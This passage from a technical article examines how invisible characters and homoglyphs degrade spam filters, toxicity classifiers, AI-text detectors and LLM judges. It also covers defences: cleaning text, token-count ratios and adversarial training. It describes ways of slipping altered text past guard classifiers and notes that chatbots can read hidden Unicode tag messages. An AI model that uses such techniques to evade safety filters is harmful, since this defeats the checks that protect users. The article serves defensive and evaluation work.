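These figures are better for comparing the two columns than for estimating how well each filter works in general. The researchers describe the messages as a random sample of 300 from their main test set, but their more precise percentages fit a total of 392. The support vector machine caught 90.5% of spam in the main test set, and a random sample of either size would be very unlikely to produce 76.8%. The description of the changes doesn't give the number of insertions per message, so the results can't be linked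 to a specific number of insertions.

### *Bad Characters* and the role of the tokenizer

BERT's strong result has a precedent in the study that first drew wide attention to the problem. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of hidden change: invisible characters, homoglyphs, controls that reverse the display order, and control characters that erase their neighbours on screen. They made up to five changes per text and applied them to five tasks:

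| Task | Systems |
|---|---|
| Translation | Facebook's English–French model, Google Translate, Microsoft Azure |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier, Google's Perspective |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | A RoBERTa model from Facebook |
| Finding names in text | A BERT model |
| Recognising emotions | A DistilBERT model |

A single hidden change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three such changes were enough to break most of them. These results are close to the worst case, because the researchers' program searched for the most damaging version of each text. A stray character picked up by copying text would usually do less harm.

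The paper's headline finding covers all four kinds of change. Invisible characters alone had a more uneven effect, and they had none on IBM's toxicity classifier, the name finder or the emotion model. In the paper's best-known example, control characters that erase text lowered an insult's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

Invisible characters did affect translation and the comparison of sentences. In one example, the RoBERTa model gave a 99.8% probability that "I am beyond proud" contradicts "Oh, what a fool I feel!" With five invisible characters added, the probability was 0.3%. For translation, Boucher and colleagues show what happened to the sentence "And I think about my father." BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, with 100 as a perfect match:

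| Insertions | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Contains *bout de course* |
| 2 | 12.4 | Contains *masse adipeuse* (body fat) |
| 3 | 1.9 | A statement about people's souls |
| 5 | 0.9 | The word *Et* ("And"), dozens of times |

The first two errors occurred because the model translated the pieces of split words as if they were separate words. One insertion split "about" into "a" and "bout", and *bout* is a French word for "end". Another split "father" into "fat" and "her".

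Boucher and colleagues suggest that three of the models were immune either because the characters were in their training data or because their tokenizers ignored them. The second explanation is much more likely for the name finder and the emotion model, because BERT's cleaning function deletes all three invisible characters in the study. IBM's classifier may have been immune for the same reason. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa has a byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's, which keeps the characters.

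### Spam filters in 2026

The spam study shows the same difference between BERT and RoBERTa. Besides training their own classifiers, Salman and colleagues tested spam filters published by other developers. Five of these were based on BERT or DistilBERT, and invisible characters reduced the share of spam they caught by between 3.5 and 22.7 percentage points. The share caught by a RoBERTa filter fell from 99.7% to 17.6%. The 99.7% figure is doubtful because the filter caught only 68.2% of spam in the main test set, but even from 68.2% the drop would be about 50 points.

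If BERT's tokenizer had deleted every inserted character, the BERT filters' performance would not have dropped. The messages may have included some characters that the tokenizer's cleaning function keeps. The size of the drop also varied a lot between filters with similar tokenizers, so training must affect it too.

Three phone apps that filter text messages caught between 78.5% and 89.6% of the unaltered spam but only 42.6% to 46.3% of the altered spam. The researchers sent these messages to real phones and found that the invisible characters arrived intact, so an app can't rely on the phone network to remove them. The researchers reported the problem to the developers six months before publication and had received no reply.

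The translation systems that Boucher and colleagues tested in 2021 were small models built for a single task, and those with limited vocabularies replaced an unfamiliar character with an unknown token. Most current language models represent such a character with its own tokens and were trained on far more text, so a few stray characters are less likely to disrupt their output.

Replacing an old BERT filter with a newer, more capable model could remove an unplanned protection, because BERT's cleaning step strips zero-width characters. Newer guard classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are often fine-tuned language models rather than descendants of BERT. *TokSuite* lists the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 as keeping zero-width characters, so a filter built on such a model doesn't strip them unless its developer adds a cleaning step.

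### A detector of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text depend on the exact tokens even more than spam filters do, because they judge style more than meaning. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa detector on English text after replacing letters with homoglyphs. With 20% of the characters replaced, detection fell from 100% to 59%. These figures are for substituted letters and don't apply to inserted invisible characters.

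Normalizing the text with NFKC made no difference, because NFKC doesn't convert letters of one script into similar-looking letters of another. A table that mapped common lookalikes to Latin letters reduced the share of missed texts from 41% to 2%. The table works well for English but would corrupt Russian or Greek text.

A more basic problem was that the detector flagged 76.3% of abstracts written by people. A filter that flags most formal writing will catch a lot of AI-written text whether or not anyone has altered it. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written text.

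Creanga and Dinu say they could not find a single threshold that worked well, which is hard to reconcile with their AUC of 1.000 in all five types of text, including academic abstracts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. At 1.000, almost every machine-written text scores higher than every human one, so at least one threshold should separate them within each type. The two results may come from different samples.

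### Large models as judges

A developer can also ask a large general-purpose model whether a text breaks the rules. This avoids several weaknesses of a small classifier, because the larger model was trained on far more unusual text and can reason or write out a clean copy before it answers.

The evidence that an LLM judge would read altered text correctly is indirect. In a small self-published test from 2026, *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted documents such as contracts correctly in every run, even with 57% of the characters replaced by homoglyphs. The test used substitution, not insertion, and measured whether the models understood the documents, not whether they could act as judges. The post also promotes its writer's text-cleaning software.

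The post's perfect score comes from just over 130 runs across four models, which is too few to rule out occasional errors. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If the runs were split evenly among the models, each model's error rate could be as high as about 9%. That would be acceptable for summarising a contract but not for many safety filters.

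The best guide to the effect of inserted characters is the work of Zhuo and colleagues. With one selector per character, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most problems but Llama-3.1-70B solved few, so a large model is not automatically a reliable judge. The answer format probably matters too. If a developer asks for an immediate "yes" or "no" to save time, the judge has to decide in one pass, like a small classifier.

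A judge costs more and takes longer to run than a small classifier, especially on altered text, which has more tokens. It may make sense to run the classifier on every message and send only suspicious ones to the judge, but this fails if the inserted characters keep the classifier from flagging a harmful message.

### Giving the filter and the model the same text

An application can avoid much of the mismatch by cleaning the text once and passing the result to both the filter and the model. If *s* is the original string and *N* is the cleaning step, both receive *N(s)*. The alternatives each leave a gap:

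| Filter receives | Model receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | The filter may fail on text the model can read |
| Original | Cleaned | The model reads the text easily, and the filter may not |
| Cleaned | Original | The filter reads the visible text, but the model may receive something the filter never saw |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | Both read the same text |

The arrangement in the second row handles insertions worst, and a developer could create it by accident. For example, a team might add a cleaning step in front of the model to improve its answers, without noticing that the filter runs earlier. The third row applies when a BERT filter protects a model with a byte-level tokenizer. This arrangement matters most for hidden messages. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* describes how some chatbots have been able to read such messages although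 their users could not.

Even when both models receive the same string, they split it into different tokens, and if the cleaning step misses a character, they process it differently. The cleaning rules must also keep the invisible characters that Persian, Indic scripts and emoji need.

Boucher and colleagues tested a more radical form of cleaning, which rendered the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition, so that the model received only what a person would see. This stopped all their invisible-character examples and most of their homoglyph examples. But the recognition software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation model's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Deleting a fixed list of invisible characters stops those examples just as well without the reading errors, so optical character recognition is more attractive against homoglyphs.

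Filtering the model's output also provides some protection. Instruction-tuned models tend to answer in ordinary text even when the request contains unusual tokens, so an output filter usually receives normal words unless the model copies the altered characters into its answer.

### Token counts as a warning sign

Altered text takes more tokens than its length suggests, so an application can calculate a simple ratio:

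R = number of tokens / number of characters

In plain English, *R* is about 0.25. The table uses the earlier example of a text with 400 characters and assumes that a single stray character adds four tokens:

| Text | Characters | Tokens | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| One invisible character inside a word | 401 | 104 | 0.26 |
| One after every character, 1 token each | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
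| One after every character, 3 tokens each | 800 | 1,600 | 2.00 |

A high ratio of tokens to visible characters is a good sign of heavy alteration, but the ratio is useless for detecting a single altered character, which can be enough to evade a keyword list. Calculating it for each short stretch of text helps a little, but rare names and technical terms also split into many tokens. Searching directly for the code points is more precise for invisible characters. The ratio is more useful for changes that no list covers. In the self-published homoglyph test, for example, the same contract grew from 881 tokens to 4,567, or 5.2 times as many, with the same number of visible characters.

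The main drawback is false alarms on ordinary text in languages other than English. A rough calculation from the averages in *TokSuite*, assuming two bytes per Farsi letter, gives an *R* of about 0.5 for Farsi and 0.27 for English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A threshold of 0.4, well above normal English, would flag nearly every Farsi message. *R* can exceed 1 for messages that are mostly emoji, because one emoji often takes several tokens.

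Developers can reduce these errors by setting a separate threshold for each language, based on ordinary text from real users. Sending a message with a high ratio for closer review, such as a check by a larger model, is also safer than blocking it automatically. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, so developers have to set the thresholds again whenever the tokenizer changes. With ByT5's tokenizer, the ratio only reflects how many bytes each character takes.

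### Training and testing with altered text

Adding altered examples to a filter's training data is another established defence. Against lookalike letters, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) compared it with two others, rules that recover the original letters and character vectors based on what the letters look like. Salman and colleagues trained their BERT classifier in two ways, once with all nine kinds of change in their study and once with only random extra letters and invisible characters:

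| Spam caught | Ordinary training | All nine kinds | Two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| With invisible characters | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| With homoglyphs | 41.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% |

The benefit for homoglyphs was large. For invisible characters, training on all nine kinds made no real difference (94.9% versus 94.6%, a gap of one message), while training on two kinds helped by almost four points. Deleting the invisible characters would probably have worked at least as well, since it would restore most of these messages to their clean versions.

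The second experiment is also more trustworthy, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the first. In one passage, the altered training examples come from the test set, and in another they come from the training set. If they came from the test set, the classifier may have been trained on some of the messages used to test it. For the second experiment, the researchers state that every example came from the training set.

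Training on all nine kinds raised the share of legitimate messages that the classifier flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%. This small increase matters because most messages are legitimate. If 5% of 10,000 messages are spam, false alarms rise from about 29 to 78, and the share of flagged messages that are legitimate rises from about 5% to 14%.

These rates come from unaltered messages and don't show what happens to people whose writing needs invisible characters. The researchers altered only spam for training. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat any invisible character as a sign of spam, and might then flag correctly spelled Persian or an ordinary family emoji. Developers can guard against this by also training on harmless messages that contain invisible characters, whether the characters were there originally or were added.

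Combining several classifiers can also increase false alarms. Salman and colleagues combined fastText, LSTM and BERT, flagging a message if any of the three did. This caught 96.2% of spam with invisible characters, slightly more than the 94.9% BERT caught alone. But it also flags every legitimate message that any of the three flags. LSTM alone flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages, so the combined rate must be at least that high, nearly ten times BERT's 0.30%. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce false alarms, but it caught only 76.8% of the altered spam because fastText and LSTM often missed the same messages.

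To measure both kinds of error, an evaluation needs at least four sets of text:

| Test set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean text that the filter should block | Ordinary misses |
| The same text with altered characters | Additional misses caused by the change |
| Clean text that the filter should allow | Ordinary false alarms |
| Legitimate text that contains invisible characters | False alarms on Persian, Indic scripts, emoji and copied passages |

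Using the same texts in the first two sets makes it easy to isolate the effect of the characters. The altered set should include some kinds of change that were not in the training data, because the homoglyph results above show how much the score depends on whether the classifier was trained on similar changes. The test should also cover the whole application, including its cleaning step and the filter's actual tokenizer. A test of the classifier alone could miss a protection that the application adds, or report one that the application has lost.
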